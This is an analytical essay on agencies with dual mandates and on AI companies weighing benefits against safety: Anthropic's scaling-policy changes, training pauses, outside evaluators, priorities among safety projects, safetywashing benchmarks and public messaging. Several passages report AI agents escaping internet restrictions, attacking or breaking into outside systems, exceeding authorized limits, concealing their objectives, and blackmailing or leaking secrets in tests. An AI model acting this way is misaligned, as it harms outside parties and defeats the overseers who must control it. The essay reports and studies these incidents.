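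The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear power and also licensed the companies that built reactors. At hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work, and critics accused the agency of playing down such doubts. According to the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters of nuclear power came to agree with opponents that separate agencies should handle development and licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave the licensing to the NRC.

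Many of the NRC's first employees had done the same work at the AEC, and Congress couldn't change their habits by changing the agency's duties. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. The accident doesn't prove the split was useless, though, because the AEC had approved the plant's construction and nobody knows how an undivided agency would have done.

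In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Workers had loaded oxygen generators, which can start a fierce fire, into a hold with no smoke detector. Accident investigators had recommended detectors in such holds eight years earlier, but the Federal Aviation Administration had refused to require them because it thought they would cost more than they were worth. After the crash, the transportation secretary asked Congress to make safety the agency's single primary mission, and Congress changed the agency's duties.

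The duty to promote aviation may have had nothing to do with that refusal. A body responsible only for safety might also reject an expensive measure that would save few lives, if the same money could save more people elsewhere.

Congress deleted the word "promoting" but still left the FAA with a duty to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The members who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's two duties were in conflict, and did not intend to change what the agency did.

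By the FAA's own figures, the risk of dying on an American airline fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. That fall cannot be credited to the new wording of the law, because airlines were also fitting better warning systems, the industry and the FAA had started a joint safety programme, and flying became safer in countries that had not changed their laws.

The new wording also did not stop the FAA from deferring to manufacturers. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. It also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

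Supporters of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in both parties, had the opposite complaint. They thought the NRC was so slow and expensive to deal with that the country was losing clean power. The first reactor to go from application to operation entirely under the NRC, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, began commercial service in 2023. Although this record looks like the result of overcautious regulation, as in the second charge, the NRC can't have caused all of the delay and expense. Costs were already climbing steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s, under the AEC, and utilities cancelled many orders in the 1970s as demand for electricity slowed.

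Congress told the NRC to include in its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025. Its staff have since completed some reviews quickly, including the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, finished in December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule. But President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to decide applications within 18 months, so nobody can say how much the mission statement contributed. It will take much longer to learn whether faster reviews miss more dangers, since serious reactor accidents are very rare.

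The new mission also falls well short of restoring the AEC, whose managers had a reactor programme of their own to defend. An official can consider the value of electricity when she sets a rule without her career depending on building reactors.

In all three cases, the measured effects are too hard to separate from other causes to settle either charge. But the histories of the NRC and the FAA suggest that changing an agency's stated purpose achieves little when the same people make the decisions under the same pressures.

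### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

An AI company that promises both to bring people the technology's benefits and to protect them from its risks has given itself a dual mandate. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures failed to keep up. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

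An unkind interpretation is that Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required no sacrifice and withdrew it when a sacrifice was needed. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have considered Kaplan's argument when it made the promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has a reason to conclude that rivals are close behind.

But an unbiased person could have made the same change. If pausing alone only lets a less careful company take the lead, even someone who cares only about safety would be right to drop the promise. A defender could add that such policies were partly meant to test practices that governments might later require, and a policy can still serve that purpose if the company sometimes revises it.

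Anthropic's description of its own progress is more troubling. Its policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup and it said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

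These details are public because Anthropic showed the private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by the time METR finished a longer investigation in the autumn, its researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

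Anthropic believed that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It is still natural to suspect motivated reasoning, because the estimate fell just on the convenient side of a threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in an earlier report, from February. So the company may have been right about the danger in both cases and still have been too easily satisfied with its evidence.

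In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold whatever the wording. That would be sensible if the companies were good at judging what is harmless, but a threshold is meant to help when their judgement fails, and it can't if they follow it only when they already agree with it.

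### Stopping at a cost

Companies that want the benefits have also stopped work this year, sometimes giving up a lot to do so. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks in August. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions.

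OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company halted the rollout on 28 September. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. A company that shelves a model it has already paid to train loses sales, so OpenAI's decision is better evidence of restraint than a delay to a model that doesn't exist yet.

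Anthropic paused some of its riskier training over the summer, after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Axios also reports that neither Anthropic nor the other company it covers was stopping altogether.

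In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the decision. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

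Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. His best example is the model Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter essay highly critical of the company, quotes his estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

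Someone who thinks the benefits have distorted these companies' judgement can explain most of the pauses as self-interest. OpenAI stopped after public embarrassments, when carrying on might have brought lawsuits or new laws. A model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell to customers such as banks. Anthropic delayed partly to protect its models from theft, which a company with no interest in safety would also want to do. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and made up for part of the lost time.

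Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. The complaint is fair, but the delay is probably genuine, because Anthropic disclosed it in October in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, and could face legal action for a false statement there. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors.

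The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but they were also joining major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors thought a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that they thought a reputation for safety was worth more than the lost time.

Each side can quote Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that the company's models have got better at concealing their objectives. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators whether or not other companies do, but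 will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Lawyers write prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits, so neither the warnings nor the reassurances are a very good guide to what Anthropic would do.

Mythos is probably the best evidence that a company pursuing a technology's benefits will stop even at a loss to itself, because Anthropic had a finished model and competitors close behind. The main weakness of this evidence is that the estimate of the loss comes from Amodei.

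### Whether a company should set its own pace

Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei means what he says, but argues that so much money predictably distorts good intentions. He thinks Amodei's concern about safety comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every part of Amodei's plan also benefits Anthropic, which could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. He concludes that the company should not set its own pace.

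Safety and ambition may conflict less than Karpf suggests. Selling shares raised about $81 billion, and Amodei could say that a company with money can afford to wait. But shareholders expect a return on that money, so Karpf is right that it brings new pressure.

Karpf is especially sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who earn similar salaries from the company or its funders will hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while collecting large fees from it.

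An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports him on this point. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the real ones were above it. Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

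Anthropic has adopted only some of these safeguards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risk, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. However, Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and some evaluators other than METR need its approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks that the AI companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, largely because they want to protect trade secrets.

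METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell which one was decisive, because either would lead to the same redactions.

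Karpf would prefer the government to enforce the rules. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and in his November essay he asks Congress for binding limits. Tech Trenches points out that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Washington, which leaked in October, was much weaker. It would have let the government ask a judge to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said soon afterwards that it would change the wording on state laws, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may ask for less in private than in public, and the law it supports next year will be better evidence of which is true than the essay is.

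Government enforcement is not enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside an AI company could also find serious problems that go unfixed unless someone has the power and the courage to act on her findings.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

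In the lawsuit experiment, people judged more evenly when they read the evidence before they knew which side they were on. AI companies always know which side they are on, but they can set the conditions for stopping before they know which model will meet them or how much money it would bring in. Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely does not specify any such conditions.

A useful condition would name a measurement, the level that triggers a stop, who takes the measurement and what has to happen before work resumes. OpenAI already has a small version of this. Fortune (2026) reports that its monitoring tools alert safety staff to worrying behaviour by a model and automatically pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes, so the pause doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to interrupt an expensive project. Deciding whether to train the next model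 is much harder to automate, because it depends on evidence that people can interpret in different ways.

Companies would still need to be able to correct a badly written condition, but the pattern of their corrections could show bias. Honest revisions should sometimes make a rule stricter, even one that is about to delay a valuable model. If a company nearly always loosens whichever rule it is about to break, the benefits are probably affecting its judgement. A simple safeguard would be to apply each change only to models that the company hasn't begun to train.

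Someone should watch the evaluators for the opposite bias, toward overstating risk, since METR loses nothing when a useful model arrives late. Its agreement that the July models posed little risk is a good sign, because an evaluator that found every model dangerous would be uninformative. Evaluators could also publish predictions about what a model will do, for others to score later.

Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, and Amodei has said that it will wait longer if its security work isn't far enough along. Anthropic could publish the security standard it means to reach before then and let METR report whether it has. METR could also check the 14-day wait if Anthropic gave it a log of every project that uses a new model. If METR found that Anthropic had missed its own standard, and Anthropic kept waiting while a competitor overtook it, the delay would be hard to explain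 as self-interest.

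## Which safety work comes first

An outside evaluator can check whether an AI company has met its own safety standard, but not whether the company should have worked on something else first. Suppose a foundation has enough money for one of these projects:

1. making AI models reliable enough to release
2. defences against engineered pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring
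3. methods for verifying a treaty that limits AI, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres
4. work on how good the future will be if people avoid a disaster, for example on how to stop a small group from seizing power with AI

Which one should come first depends partly on why the foundation wants to reduce risk.

| Project | Benefit-based view | Protection view | Refusal view |
|---|---|---|---|
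| Reliable models | High, because people can't benefit from a model they can't trust | High only if people will use the model anyway | Low, because it helps to sell the technology |
| Pandemic defences | Fairly high, because a pandemic could delay or end the benefits | High, because they protect people with or without AI | High, because the danger exists without AI |
| Treaty verification | High if it lets rivals slow down together | High if governments might sign | Highest, because a ban that nobody can check won't last |
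| Quality of the future | High, because it makes the benefits larger | Low if only present lives count, higher for someone who wants humanity to flourish | Mixed, because much of the work assumes that people will build the technology |

Pandemic defences rank high on every view. They also give opponents of superintelligence an answer to the objection that humanity may need it to survive the next pandemic. The views differ most on how high to rank work on reliability.

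The order also depends on what the foundation's money would add. Companies already pay for reliability because their customers want it, so a foundation that cares only about reaching cures might still do more good by paying for vaccines. Verification work achieves little unless governments sign a treaty, though a good way of checking compliance could help persuade them to sign.

### What a safer century is worth

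Many people would give the foundation a simpler rule and have it fund whatever most reduces the risk of extinction, because humanity would lose its whole future if it went extinct. The philosopher Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that if the risk is as high as these people fear, there may be much less future to lose.

He starts with a model in which every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

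v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and keeps a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r.
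3. The project therefore adds f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

Cutting the risk, r, by a given proportion is worth the same however large r is. When r is higher, the project is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter by the same proportion. Cutting r by a tenth, for example, is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

A tenth of a century's value is still a great deal. If the risk is 20 per cent, the project lowers it by two percentage points, which would save an average of 160 million of the eight billion people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some mitigation may be worth its cost for the sake of present people alone, and denies only that its value is astronomical.

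Higher risk strengthens the argument from present lives. Of the total gain, f × r × v comes from this century, and this part grows with the risk. The rest comes from later centuries. So someone who wants to protect the people around her has more reason to fund the project if she is pessimistic about the risk, while pessimism gives no additional reason to someone who cares about the whole future.

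### If a technology makes later centuries safe

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose that after this century the risk falls to a much lower level, s. A surviving humanity then has v/s to look forward to, counting this century, and the project adds

f × r × v/s

With r at 20 per cent, s at 0.1 per cent and f at 10 per cent, the project's value is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 centuries' worth instead of 0.1. In this case, a higher risk today makes the project more valuable.

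The gain is smaller if the dangerous period lasts longer, because humanity must also survive the later dangerous centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries, of the same 10 per cent cut.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

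(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a 0.1 per cent risk, but its formula and its own table give 16.)

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. Either can expect a long and happy life if he survives the dangerous period. The first should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has left.

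So the long-run argument for mitigation needs a reason to expect safety soon, and he finds the usual ones weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that even if large countries acted for the whole world, each would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as it has now, which is far too small a change to explain such a large fall in risk. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would help against asteroids, but Ord puts total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would also be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

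The third is Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to how much people consume, while most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from new technology, which doesn't become less dangerous when people consume less.

In a footnote, he mentions but doesn't pursue a fourth possibility, that advanced AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. Many people who worry about AI see this as the main reason to expect a safe future. If they are right, the enormous value of surviving this century depends on AI later ending the danger. Someone who wants to protect future generations for their own sake would then need the technology's benefits as much as Amodei does.

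AI could lower later risks, but so could a lasting ban on superintelligence, if superintelligence were itself most of the danger. The ban would have to last for a very long time, though. Reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent a century matters so much only because humanity could then expect to survive for about a thousand centuries, and no treaty has lasted for even a small fraction of that time.

More modest projects can also have lasting effects. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them is worth five ninths of a century, more than five times as much as the same cut in this century alone. This is a reason to favour defences that later generations can maintain, such as a network for detecting new pathogens, over a fix for an AI model that its developer will replace next year.

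### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher MacAskill (2025) thinks people who care about the long run have focused too much on avoiding disaster. His essay *Introducing Better Futures* opens *Better Futures* (2025), a series from the research organisation Forethought. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding extinction and other catastrophes that would leave a future of almost no value, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if people survive.

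He gives an example close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives would be only 10 per cent as good as the best one it could achieve. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing the entire risk to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. The shortfall in the value of surviving futures is therefore a problem 36 times as large as the risk to survival. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the whole risk, because 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10.

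The 10 per cent is the most questionable number here. MacAskill thinks a world without today's worst flaws, which most people would call a utopia, might still be far from the best future people could reach. Someone who thinks peace, health and freedom for everyone would be nearly as good as the best possible future might put the figure at 90 per cent. Removing the risk to survival would then be worth 20 per cent of 90, or 18, and perfecting the future 80 per cent of 10, or 8, so survival would be the larger problem.

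MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that people may not be able to do much about how good the future will be. The 72 per cent is the value of solving the problem completely, and nobody knows how to do that. On his numbers, adding one percentage point to the quality of the future is worth eight times as much as adding one point to the chance of survival. Work on quality therefore comes first only if a point of quality is less than eight times as hard to gain, and it might well be harder than that. Public health officials know roughly how a vaccine saves lives, but it is difficult to tell whether a law about property in space passed this century would still have any effect in a thousand years, or whether that effect would be good. MacAskill concludes only that work on quality and work on survival deserve broadly similar priority.

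Thorstad's model also makes it less valuable to improve the long-term future, because that future may be short. But it reduces the value of improving the future and the value of preventing extinction in the same proportion. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, making every future century 10 per cent better is worth 0.4 centuries, while cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, the improvement is worth 80 centuries and the cut in risk is worth 20. The lasting improvement is worth four times as much in both cases, so doubts about how long humanity will last are a reason to help people now but don't favour survival over improving the future.

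On the benefit-based view, making the future better is a direct way to increase the benefits. It matters less to someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today, and MacAskill agrees that special duties to them generally favour work on survival. But some of the work he recommends would protect them too, such as making it less likely that a few people use AI to gain control of everything. A dictator who did so ten years from now would rule over most people alive today.

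### Developing the protective technologies first

A foundation can also consider the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them (Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002).

The usual precedent is low-emission energy, which governments supported because it could replace fuels that warm the climate, so people could keep their electricity and still reduce the danger. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to biology and AI. They recommend advancing three sorts of technology: safety technologies that make a dangerous one less harmful, defences against it, and substitutes that do the same job. A guard that stops a model from helping to design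 a pathogen would be a safety technology, and a vaccine would be a defence. Chemical synthesis is already a substitute for using mirror bacteria to make mirror-image drugs. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

Speeding up protective technologies appeals to people with very different views because they don't have to agree on whether the dangerous technology should ever exist. For example, people who want the benefits of AI models that know a lot of biology and people who oppose those models can both support a vaccine that makes releasing them safer. Speeding up a protective technology is also much easier than slowing a dangerous one. A single foundation can pay for a vaccine, but slowing AI requires the agreement of companies and governments that want to build it.

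The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Prediction can be hard even for a technology that seems purely protective, such as asteroid defence. Astronomers can look for asteroids without endangering anyone, but a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that Ord and other leading pessimists oppose research into deflection for this reason. They expect people to use the technology for mining or war, and think it is more likely to cause an impact than to prevent one.

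Nielsen has a similar worry about AI. He argues in *ASI existential risk* that much of the work on making AI do what people intend also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and leaves the world just as vulnerable to the dangerous technologies that AI could help to create. In a passage from *Which Future?* (2026) that Nottingham quotes, Nielsen compares building a powerful, well-behaved AI to making matches "safe" for fire. The comparison fits misuse better than accidents, because safety matches, which light only on a special surface, do prevent accidental fires but don't prevent arson.

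### Safety work that also makes products better

A foundation needs to know how often safety work also makes AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They combined the results of 12 general benchmarks into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that capability and safety put the models in the same order, −1 that the orders were opposite, and 0 that they were unrelated.

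| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
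| Not repeating the user's own opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the tests mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The tests that tracked capability often measured what a model knows, while several of the others measured what it does. A model can recognize that fraud is wrong and still help someone commit it.

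How researchers calculate a score also matters. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 on the same test, because one of them also improves when the model answers more questions correctly.

These results are dated, since developers have replaced all of those models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 in fictional situations where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models, those that did better on two tests of knowledge were somewhat more likely to misbehave, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. Among 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Both changes could be due to chance, and the researchers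 describe their analysis as exploratory.

Individual models differed far more than these trends suggest. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85 per cent of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1 per cent. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study can't establish the cause. Another test, *PropensityBench* (2025), found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly users rate a model and how safely it behaves. So the best recent evidence is that greater capability alone does little to make a model behave well.

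Safety may not be a single quality that can be correlated with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyses the 2024 data and reports that many of the tests unrelated to capability were also barely related to one another, apart from the three on jailbreaks. Some tests are also easy to game. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models on spotting unsafe behaviour in records of other AI systems, and found that answering "unsafe" every time would earn a better headline score than five of the models did. A foundation that paid for higher scores could end up funding models that label everything unsafe.

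These correlations compare capable models with less capable ones, but the foundation needs to know how a particular piece of safety work affects a model's capability. Finding that out requires training similar models with and without the safety work. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes such an experiment. Models trained on material prepared for safety resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones and did about as well on general tests. A review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), also finds that training aimed at safety reduced models' vulnerability by substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. So at least some safety work adds little capability.

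A model can be a better product without scoring higher on general tests. A bank would pay more for one that strangers can't trick into emptying an account. Recent definitions of safety also make some overlap between safety and commercial value unavoidable. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers increasingly count helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for instance when a model explains why it is refusing a request, and customers like such explanations too.

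### Whether the overlap is a gain or a fault

On the benefit-based view, it is usually an advantage when safety work also makes the technology more useful. It becomes a drawback when the extra capability adds more danger than the work removes. For example, if a project makes AI's benefits 10 per cent larger but lowers the chance of reaching them from 90 to 80 per cent, their expected value falls from 90 to 88 per cent of the original benefits.

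Even when the overlap is beneficial, it is a poor reason for the foundation to fund the work. Tanglao (2024), in *p2103 optimism*, quotes Nielsen's advice to work on "non-market safety", the kind that customers won't buy. Here, that would mean pandemic defences or verification.

On the protection view, the value of a safety improvement depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a fix halves the number of dangerous mistakes a model makes per task, and companies then trust it with four times as many tasks. The total number of dangerous mistakes doubles. If the companies would have given the model those tasks anyway, the fix halves the total, and someone who holds the protection view should welcome it even if it also makes the companies richer.

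Someone who never wants superintelligence built will consider the overlap a fault, at least in work on the most advanced systems. The overlap is a harder problem for someone who would allow superintelligence once people know how to build it safely. Meeting her condition requires research that could bring superintelligence closer before the rest of the safety work is finished. She might prefer to fund tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous without making it more capable. A reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims would be very useful to her, although a company whose model passed would probably use the result to sell it.

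## How the reason for safety work is explained to the public

A foundation that has chosen its safety projects still has to explain them to donors, voters and officials. Suppose it wants a law requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their most powerful models before release. Its spokesperson could begin with the benefits, saying that new medicines will arrive sooner if no disaster interrupts the work, or with the harm, saying that an untested model might help someone make a weapon. She could also begin by demanding that companies stop until they can show their models are safe, and offer the tests as a way to check.

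She could truthfully say all of this and ask for the same law each time, but how she opens affects who listens and what they suspect she wants.

### Amodei's turn to hope

Until late 2024, Dario Amodei talked in public mostly about the dangers of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that he did this partly because he thought work on the risks had more leverage, and partly because of how talk about benefits sounds. People may hear propaganda when the head of an AI company describes the wonderful things AI will do. He was also put off by leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". And he thought that mentioning uploaded minds and space travel makes a forecast sound like science fiction, so that people take it less seriously and suspect that the future it describes would suit only a small subculture.

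He wrote about the benefits anyway because he had come to think that fear is "not enough: we need hope as well". Many of the dangers set people against one another, so he wanted to describe an outcome in which everyone gains, to give them a reason to put their quarrels aside.

Losey, in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, called the essay a breath of fresh air and noted that Amodei had been known for a cautious, even gloomy, outlook. Hope is more convincing from a man with that reputation than from a salesman, but only to readers who know about the reputation.

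Others thought Amodei hid too much in the essay. Under a copy of it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one critic pointed out that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on his website or Anthropic's. Both used "catastrophic" instead, which most readers could take to mean something as small as $100 million in damage. The critic thought Amodei was filtering which of his beliefs he shared, as one would expect from someone running a company that sells AI. Another commenter replied that Amodei mentions the risks in his first paragraph, then says plainly that the essay is about what happens if everything goes right.

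That is a good defence of the essay, because an author may write about one side of a subject if he says so. It works less well for the company, because the critic complained that the dangers were missing everywhere else too. The critic also doubted, somewhat sarcastically, that an equally thorough account of them would soon follow.

Amodei did publish an essay on the risks, but 15 months later. Until then, the fullest public account of what he expected from AI was his essay on its benefits. He opened the later essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence", so he had evidently become less afraid of sounding like science fiction. Mowshowitz thought the essay would suit people who know the basics, haven't thought much about AI, and are willing to listen because of who wrote it. Anthropic has since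 explicitly warned investors of existential risk in its prospectus.

### What people already believe

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, just before the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, and "Superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. They then rated reasons for and against developing each.

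| Reason | Share who call it a good reason |
|---|---|
| To develop expert-level AI: curing diseases | 83% |
| To develop expert-level AI: faster economic growth | 70% |
| Not to develop expert-level AI: mass unemployment | 61% |
| To develop superhuman AI: solving major scientific challenges | 67% |
| To develop superhuman AI: ending disease, ageing and death | 58% |
| Not to develop superhuman AI: possible human extinction | 66% |

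Most people in the survey accepted the benefits and the risks as good reasons for safety work, so a speaker who dismisses either will contradict much of her audience. The results also suggest that cures are a more popular promise than an end to death, although the two questions were about different systems.

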